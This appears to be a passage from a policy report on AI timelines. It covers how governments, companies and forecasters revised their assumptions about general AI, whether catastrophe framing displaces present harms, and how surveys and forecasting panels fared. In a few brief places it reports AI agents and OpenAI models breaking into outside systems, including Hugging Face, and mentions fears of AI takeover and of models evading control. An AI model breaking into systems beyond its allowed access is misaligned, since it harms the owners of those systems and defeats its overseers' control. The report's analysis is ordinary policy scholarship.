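
### Testing the earlier cases

| Case | What changed | Best explanation |
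|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 2012 to 2023 | AI advanced greatly, but the main danger was still a weapon that attacks the wrong target | Mandate |
| Britain, 2023 | Ministers announced a summit in June, and officials published a range of AGI dates in October | Alarm and outside pressure |
| Gladstone AI and the US-China commission, 2024 | Both treated AGI as urgent but gave opposite advice on computing power | Mandate and values |
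| Britain and the United States, 2025 | Bias lost priority without any new forecast | Politics |
| White House Accord, 2026 | AI agents broke into outside systems, and companies then agreed to controls | Incidents |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | The group moved its dates much earlier and called for an urgent pause, but feared the same dangers as before | Timeline, for the remedy only |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The company expected research to double in speed and declared its threshold met | Timeline, under the company's own rule |

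The British case is less certain than the table suggests. The published forecast came too late to cause the summit, but the Government Office for Science had been consulting experts since April, and Sunak had met the heads of three AI companies in May. Ministers may therefore have heard short timeline estimates in private before they chose their priorities.

Timeline assumptions seem to have mattered most where they let authors leave out a danger. In 2025, for example, Brookings accepted that general intelligence was dangerous but set the danger aside because it considered it far off. The forecast probably mattered less to the National Security Commission on AI, which wrote "decades away" without a source and would have put China first anyway because of its task.

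A short timeline, by contrast, is not enough to put loss of control on the agenda. The US-China commission recommended a crash programme to build AGI but no measures to keep it under control. The central claim therefore holds best in a limited form: a long timeline can justify ignoring a catastrophe, but a short one only makes people act faster, and which actions they take depends on their other beliefs.

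In a study described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read either no forecast or a forecast that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The nearer dates made people slightly more worried at most, and did not change their support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Officials might react differently because, unlike the public, they have budgets and planning horizons. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a nearer date changes priorities by itself.

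### What governments write about

Two studies measured governments' attention directly by counting the risks in their documents. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covered the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Both studies used the same list of 24 risks.

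| Risk | Share of federal documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 49% | 16% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as races to build AI | 37% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 27% | 44% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 18% | 11% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 61% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 6% | 0% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 5% | 44% |

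A committee's survey of AI covers more risks than a narrow federal bill, so the order of risks within each column is more informative than the gap between columns. Federal authors wrote most about security and competition, while state committees wrote most about discrimination, privacy and jobs. Both groups worked mostly in the same years and could read the same forecasts, but they have different responsibilities. The federal government handles defence and foreign rivals, while states run schools and many public services. This is good evidence that their mandates explain the difference in focus.

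Hung and colleagues suggest that some risks also get more attention because they fit existing regulatory categories. Privacy and computer security have established rules, but nobody has a template for harm caused by many AI agents interacting, and only nine of the 684 documents mentioned this kind of harm.

African governments, which mostly buy advanced AI instead of building it, are another comparison. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They found that all fourteen strategies put a strong emphasis on economic development, and they rated six of them low on safety. When governments discussed safety, they wrote mainly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and gave little attention to concentrated power,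 dependence on foreign technology or the dangers of more capable systems.

Iluobe and Selvan barely mention timelines in explaining these priorities. In their account, governments short of money for hospitals and electricity put growth first, and regulators already know how to handle privacy complaints from identifiable victims. Technology companies also influence which issues governments take up. They argue that poorer countries can't leave safety until later, because disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm and because infrastructure and standards are hard to change once adopted. Iluobe and Selvan draw only on public statements, which are a poor guide to what governments spend or enforce.

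Politicians do pay attention to some harms that are mostly in the future. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how members of 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, found that lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53% of what speakers presented as threats. The size and timing of those losses are uncertain too, but voters can easily imagine losing a job, and parliaments have dealt with unemployment before.

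### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics say that attention to existential risk diverts effort from people already harmed by AI. Regulators have limited staff and legislators have limited time, and a minister who discusses rogue machines at a summit has less time there to discuss welfare algorithms. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that the idea of existential risk has already shaped policy. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023. California's SB 1047 was meant to prevent harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

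On this view, a debate about hypothetical machines also suits the companies, because it draws attention away from who owns the data centres, who depends on them and whom the police use AI to watch. Bareis and colleagues found that few of the 81 papers considered such questions, although any future AI would develop out of these conditions.

Their examples show influence but not displacement, because none of them includes work on present harms that stopped as a result. They write that investors close to Vice-President JD Vance helped to bring existential risk into the centre of American policy, but the administration revoked the duty to report on dangerous models, which is evidence against that claim. The funding evidence is also ambiguous. Open Philanthropy has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety, but on the first day of the Bletchley summit ten American foundations pledged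 more than $200 million for work focused on present harms.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their effects would be.

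Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, compared with the control group. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction. But that difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

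The experiments measured public concern, not government agendas. Someone filling in a survey can rate two dangers highly, while an official with one vacancy has to choose between a specialist in discrimination and one in biological weapons. Reading five headlines is also very different from years of lobbying and news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the findings count against a simple theory of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

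The document counts help fill this gap. In the state reports, loss of control cannot have displaced discrimination, because no committee mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. The hope of economic gain competed more strongly with present harms for the committees' attention. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and that in agriculture they named no risks at all. Eleven of the 18 committees gave economic growth as a reason for their work. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups.

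The federal figures are more ambiguous, since more documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination. Dangerous capabilities may have displaced discrimination, or the difference may reflect the federal government's responsibility for security. Of the federal documents that mention discrimination, 43% describe detailed measures against it, compared with 33% for dangerous capabilities. The published totals combine six years, so they can't show which explanation is right. A better test would count documents year by year and check whether mentions of discrimination declined as catastrophic risks gained attention, and whether the decline began before the change of president in 2025.

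The Senate, at least, took up both subjects. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, looking for signs of industry influence. Three hearings were about general rules, one featured testimony from industry insiders, and the other two were about journalism and election deepfakes.

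### What worries AI researchers

Both sides of this dispute appeal to experts. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% of the 3,718 coded answers named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

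This is strong evidence that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. It doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because someone who sees a 5% chance of it may still worry more about fraud. In an earlier survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

The low figure is also less unusual than it looks, because the answers were spread over about fifty topics. Nearly a quarter of them concerned malicious, careless or excessive use, but bias, the usual example of a present harm, came up in only 4.5% and privacy in 4%. Alignment and control, which Karanam counted separately from existential risk, accounted for another 4%.

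### Did dismissing the danger leave governments unprepared?

The opposing charge is that officials who wait for proof of a danger leave themselves too little time to build safeguards. *Nature*'s editorial treats existential risk as competing with present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises the editorial from the standpoint of risk management and asks why people shouldn't care about both. Its title refers to the principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the lower the bar should be for taking it seriously, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

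There is some evidence for this charge. The White House's 2016 plan to watch for milestones lapsed within a year. The European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, a month after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Public opinion may add to the problem. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of Swedish expectations, warns that governments may invest too little in long-term safety if the public thinks transformative AI is unlikely.

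But dismissal was only one cause of the delays. European lawmakers lost time to lobbying and negotiation after they had accepted that general-purpose models needed rules, and the American reporting requirement ended because of an election. No one can show that an earlier start would have prevented the break-in, since neither OpenAI nor any government had foreseen the software flaw the models exploited.

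Politicians can also hold both views at once. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems. The committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. Anyone who accepts that catastrophic risks cannot be ruled out has a reason to pay for such indicators now, even if they agree that fears for human existence are exaggerated.

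### Is AGI a myth?

Some critics reject the dispute about dates because they regard AGI as a myth. They argue that the term has no stable meaning, so a forecast of AGI's arrival predicts nothing in particular. But the forecast still influences governments, which may exempt companies from ordinary rules or build data centres for them in pursuit of a machine that nobody can define. The myth also makes today's products look like early versions of a mind, when they are commercial software whose owners can be held responsible.

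The review by Bareis and colleagues can be used to support this argument, although they were criticizing the literature on existential risk. Many of the papers they reviewed define dangerous AI by comparing it with people, often through contests such as chess. Others define it by consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, which outsiders cannot observe. A regulator can't write a test for any of these. The criticism also applies to the US-China commission, which asked Congress to fund a race to AGI and defined AGI in two incompatible ways.

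The reply is that AI can be dangerous whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face. Some researchers cited by Stix and Maas argue that AI well below human level could already pose catastrophic risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further, describing how existing systems could worsen other known threats to humanity. The British government's scientists took a similar approach in 2023, when they asked about dangerous abilities instead of AGI.

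Accepting this reply means accepting much of the critics' case, since a government could then drop "AGI" from its plans and lose little. But the government would still need to forecast when models will acquire particular dangerous abilities, and those forecasts could also be wrong.

### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on dates

Stix and Maas propose that the two camps work together through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same measure for different reasons without settling their underlying dispute. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The method suits urgent problems on which people can't resolve their disagreements soon.

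They suggest four subjects for such agreements: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and limits on technology that secretly steers people's behaviour. On the last subject, a transparency law could win votes both from people who want to stop companies from manipulating customers and from people who fear that a future regime could use the same tools to make its values permanent.

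Stix and Maas also argue that division is harmful because policymakers start to treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups. They cite a public feud in 2003 between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, which reduced their subject to a caricature. They contrast this with the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who kept to a few concrete goals, won over officials and helped to prepare the 1972 treaty that limited those systems.

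Biden's executive order of 2023 came close to such an agreement, since it covered both discrimination and models that might evade control. It also shows a weakness of such agreements. The order satisfied both camps of specialists, but a later president who rejected much of what each wanted revoked it. Stix and Maas add that an agreement may collapse when AI changes and the hidden differences start to matter, or may be too vague to commit anyone to anything, as with many statements in favour of "responsible AI". They therefore want each agreement to name a specific measure, such as a certification scheme with listed tests.

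The method works less well for measures that one camp considers harmful. Someone who expects loss of control in 2027 sees a ban on training above a set limit as essential, while someone who expects slow progress may object that it protects the largest companies' existing models from new rivals. They cannot set their forecasts aside, because they disagree about the forecasts themselves.

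## How fast the assumptions were revised after 2022, and by what mechanisms

Forecasters outside government are the obvious comparison for judging whether an institution was slow to revise its assumptions. They moved their predicted dates many years earlier after 2022, although their longer record is less steady than summaries suggest.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the answers of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 with those of 2,778 in October 2023. All had recently published at leading AI venues. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another asked the same about every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour.

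| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in about fifteen months. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

Over a longer period, expert opinion has moved in both directions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. The respondents and definitions were different, but the date from the 2023 survey falls within that range. Of 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry, 15 had later expected dates in the newer surveys.

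The 13-year change matters less than it seems to an official who plans ten years ahead, because 2060 and 2047 are both far beyond that horizon. Respondents also estimated when the chance would reach 10%, giving 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey, both within ten years. An official who prepared for one-in-ten dangers therefore had reason to act before ChatGPT, but the median alone gave little reason to act even afterwards.

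### Why two similar questions gave answers 69 years apart

Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every job by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the economic deployment that full automation also requires. The survey's wording doesn't support this, because both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some may have thought about adoption anyway, but Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap.

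They suggest that the difference may come from how the questions were asked. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than somebody thinking about "tasks" in general. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The samples also differed, with 1,714 people answering about tasks and 774 about occupations.

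Even for a single question, the answers depended on how it was presented. Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that to produce a single date, analysts have to fit a continuous curve to each person's few answers and then decide how to combine the curves.

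An official can take either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey, and each date would support a different policy. The direction of change is more reliable than either date, since the answers to both survey questions were earlier in 2023 than in 2022.

Critics also object to who answers the survey and what it asks. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and only about 14% took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, which answers part of this objection. Dietterich also complained that the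 survey did not ask people to justify their predictions. This is harder to answer, because a minister who reads "2047" can't tell how much thought respondents gave it.

### Forecasting platforms and panels

On forecasting platforms, people can revise their estimates at any time instead of waiting for the next survey. On Metaculus, a public platform, the estimated time until AGI had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. They think the shift to earlier dates is more credible because it also appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But these methods are not fully independent, since the people who use one can read the results of the others.

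The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The experts gave a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant. One reader argued that the institute had misreported the answers to this question.

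By October 2026, some of the panel's shorter forecasts could be checked against events, and Todd (2026) checked them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most panellists had expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but they passed $100 billion by July.

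The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one Millennium Prize problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd chose which questions to present and, as a member of the panel, was partly scoring himself. But he reports his own failures and notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on national output and employment so far.

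### The shifts of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published its estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Many forecasters changed their dates within three weeks, and the AI Futures Project did so after five days. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) collected further revisions in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

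On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Legg had been giving about even odds for 2028 in interviews since at least 2023, so this was a much smaller change than Sentinel's.

Nobody can yet test any of these methods on AGI itself. The best evidence about such forecasts is still Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 past predictions, in which experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. Todd's scores are better evidence in one respect, because they concern dated questions with clear outcomes. But predicting next year's test scores is a different skill from predicting when AI will replace AI researchers, and the superforecasters' results suggest that skill in one field may not carry over to another.

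### How long each institution took

The revision lag ends when an official text drops the old assumption. That text may not require anyone to act, so the table also shows when the first binding effect came.

| Institution and assumption | First contrary evidence | First revised text | First binding effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government, 2016: general AI is decades away and should hardly affect policy | GPT-3, June 2020 | Executive order, October 2023 | Reporting duty in the same order, revoked in January 2025 | 40 months to both |
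| European Commission, April 2021: every AI system has an intended purpose | Consultation responses citing GPT-3, August 2021 | Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Duties from August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Under 4 months to the text, 60 to enforcement |
| British government, March 2023: the danger from AGI is improbable and rules can wait | GPT-4, two weeks earlier | Discussion papers, October 2023 | None by February 2024 | 7 months to the text |
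| California's governor, September 2024: catastrophic harm is hypothetical | Anthropic's extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Expert report, June 2025 | SB 53, January 2026 | 1 month to the text, 8 to the law |
| Anthropic, August 2026: research has sped up by less than a factor of two | METR's study, completed 29 October 2026 | Investor document, 2 November 2026 | Threshold declared met under the company's own policy, 10 November 2026 | 4 days to the text, 12 to the declaration |

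The starting dates are open to dispute. GPT-3 was a clear sign that one model could do many kinds of work, but few people outside the field noticed it. Counting from ChatGPT's release instead of GPT-3's would cut the American lag from 40 months to 11. The earlier date is fairer for a government that had promised to watch for this kind of sign. Anthropic's evidence had been building for longer than the table suggests, because the company had already called a doubling plausible in the private version of its August report.

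The lags get shorter towards the bottom of the table, but the later revisions were also easier, so this doesn't prove that institutions learned to revise faster. Anthropic's decision needed the agreement of a few executives, while the European Union's needed a majority in Parliament and the support of most member states. Californian lawmakers could rework a bill from the previous year.

Wording can change quickly with little effect. The Slovenian draft appeared less than four months after critics had pointed out the gap, but it would have exempted the makers of general-purpose systems from every duty. British officials wrote in October 2023 that they could not rule out an existential threat, but no law followed. President Trump's order of September 2026 was the most extreme case, requiring agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" without adding a duty for any company.

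Biden imposed the reporting requirement by executive order, which was much faster than passing a law, but the requirement lasted less than fifteen months. The EU took much longer to pass its law, but a new Commission cannot simply cancel it.

### The European Union's 44 months

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Negotiators took the first 12 months to agree on a text, and the duties began to apply 20 months later. For the last 12 months, as Uuk puts it, the rules "sat without teeth". Counting from the consultation responses of August 2021 brings the total to 60 months.

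Thirty-two of the 44 months came after lawmakers had accepted that these models needed rules. For most of that time, the Commission was hiring specialists, experts were drafting the Code of Practice and companies were preparing to comply. A better forecast in 2023 would not have shortened this period much, but one in 2021 could have helped more, because the Commission could have started hiring and drafting while the models were still much weaker.

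How much the wait matters depends on how fast the technology improves. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would have grown about 45-fold in 44 months.

### Comparing the mechanisms

Governments and companies have used seven mechanisms to correct their assumptions. These mechanisms differ in how fast they work, whether the people judging the evidence are independent, and whether anyone has to act on the result.

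| Mechanism | Speed | Independence | Power to compel action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public shock, such as ChatGPT or the break-ins of 2026 | Weeks to a year | No institution controls it | None in law, but politicians find it hard to ignore |
| Standing monitoring, as the White House planned in 2016 | Months, if the staff exist | Low, because officials report to other officials | None unless a response is fixed beforehand |
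| Periodic scientific reports | One to five years, or months with interim updates | High | None |
| Government testing bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Weeks or months after access to a model | Independent of companies but not of ministers | Cannot block a release |
| Thresholds that officials can amend | Months in the EU; California's legislature must pass a law | Officials decide | High, because existing duties then cover more models |
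| Capability triggers at AI companies | Days | Low, because the company judges itself | Only over that company |
| Expert panels that can raise an alarm | Months | High in the EU, which bars members with ties to AI providers | Indirect, because a regulator has to follow up |

Periodic reports can be very slow. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, whose first panel JASON relied on in 2017, reports about every five years. Its second edition came out in 2021 and its third in 2026 (Smith 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Every revision in the table above except the Slovenian draft came between ChatGPT's release and the third edition. Sarma and colleagues think even annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, and the International AI Safety Report had already added interim updates for this reason.

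The EU's arrangement comes closest to combining independence with power, because the AI Office can act on an alert from its scientific panel. Capability triggers work faster, but outsiders have to trust a company's account of its own progress. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most important leading indicator of rapid gains, and acknowledge that companies are best placed to measure it. They therefore want companies to develop standard ways of recording it, although each company may be reluctant to publish the figures before its rivals do.

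### What would have worked without ChatGPT?

Suppose that OpenAI had never released a popular chatbot and that all seven mechanisms had existed in June 2020, when GPT-3 came out. GPT-3 would not have reached the compute thresholds, which are far above the computation used to train it. It was also too weak and unreliable to meet the capability triggers for biological weapons or automated research. That would have been the right result, since the model did not need such safeguards.

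GPT-3 should have changed the forecast, and the White House's 2016 milestones were suited to prompting that change. If a small team had still been responsible for checking the list in 2020, it could have reported that one method was replacing several. The report might have had no effect, because nobody had decided what should happen next. But a duty to review official forecasts whenever a milestone was reached would have cost little and could have given the government more than two years' warning before ChatGPT.

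Most of the other mechanisms exist partly because of ChatGPT. Britain's testing body, the EU's compute threshold and scientific panel, and the first capability triggers published by AI companies all date from 2023 or later. Before that, lawmakers depended mainly on consultations and outside advice. These had some effect in Brussels, but not enough to produce the stricter rules for the most capable models.

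The events of November 2026 are more encouraging. The public could not see how fast Anthropic's research was going, and no new product revealed it. A company rule written in advance and an outside evaluator with access to internal data were enough to prompt the declaration. Both depended on Anthropic's consent, however, and a company that wanted to avoid the question could have refused access or written a vaguer rule.

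### Forecasters who publish their errors

Economic forecasters have a stronger routine for finding their errors. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances, to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year. The Office compares its forecasts with what happened, looks for the causes of any differences, and publishes the results.

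After the financial crisis, the office repeatedly forecast that productivity growth would return to roughly its earlier rate, and growth repeatedly fell short. Its evaluations showed that the errors were in the same direction year after year. The office substantially lowered its assumption in 2017, about seven years after its first forecast. Publishing the errors gave anyone who disagreed with the assumption an official record to cite, but it did not make the revision fast.

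None of the public bodies in these cases has a comparable duty for AI timelines. The European Commission must evaluate its law and California's technology department must review its definitions, but neither has to report how earlier expectations about AI turned out. The National Security Commission on AI closed in 2021, so it will never have to account for "decades away". People outside government have taken up some of this work. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected predictions from 421 people and promised to compare them all with the results at the end of the year.

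Official forecasts would first have to become precise enough to grade. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution counts, that forecast scores (1 − 0.07)², or about 0.86. A 50% forecast would score 0.25. One bad score proves little, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but a long series of scores can show that a forecaster is consistently too slow or too fast.

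Nobody can check a forecast of "decades away" in this way until decades have passed, but governments could publish forecasts for the next year or two. Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly done so already. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, which implies that models in August 2026 should complete tasks about twice as long as they could in December. The institute could report each year whether its last estimate held and explain any difference, much as the budget office does.

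### Revising too far

Officials can also overreact to a burst of progress, as some AI pioneers did. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous collection, quotes Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. The collection includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such forecasts are right, but it shows that leading researchers can be wrong by decades.

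More recent forecasts have also predicted advances too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and found that four were wrong because their dates were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd's finding that most people underestimated AI is compatible with this result, because the ledger picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold, while Todd looked mostly at panels and surveys, where bold answers are averaged with cautious ones.

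Careful forecasters make the same mistake. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that by August 2025 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks half the time. By December, the best model METR had tested could complete tasks of nearly five hours at that rate. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" after improving their methods. Less than three months later, they moved their dates much earlier because of a speed-up they had thought very unlikely.

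A particular danger in late 2026 is counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose an official starts with a 30% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, or odds of 3 to 7, and that METR's report is three times as likely to appear if this is true as if it is false. The report raises the odds to 9 to 7, or about 56%. The official then learns that three well-known forecasters have moved their dates. If they did so because they had read the same report, the estimate should hardly change. An official who treats each move as equally strong new evidence will triple the odds three more times and reach 97%. The figures are invented, but most of the shifts in November did follow one report about one company.

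Hedging against a recent acceleration can also lead to forecasting errors. In early 2025, Todd was unsure whether faster AI progress would last, so he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. The faster rate continued, and those forecasts underestimated progress. His approach was still reasonable given what he knew, and it would have worked well if progress had slowed again.

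Officials can't know in advance which error they are making, so how hard a measure is to reverse matters as much as the forecast. If progress slows, a government can reassign testing staff, and the European Commission can raise its compute threshold as well as lower it. Companies can resume a delayed training run. A treaty or a new military programme is much harder to undo, so it is reasonable to want evidence from more than one company before committing to either. Google DeepMind, for example, reported no significant speed-up of its own in October 2026. But waiting for confirmation is also risky if METR is right about the pace.
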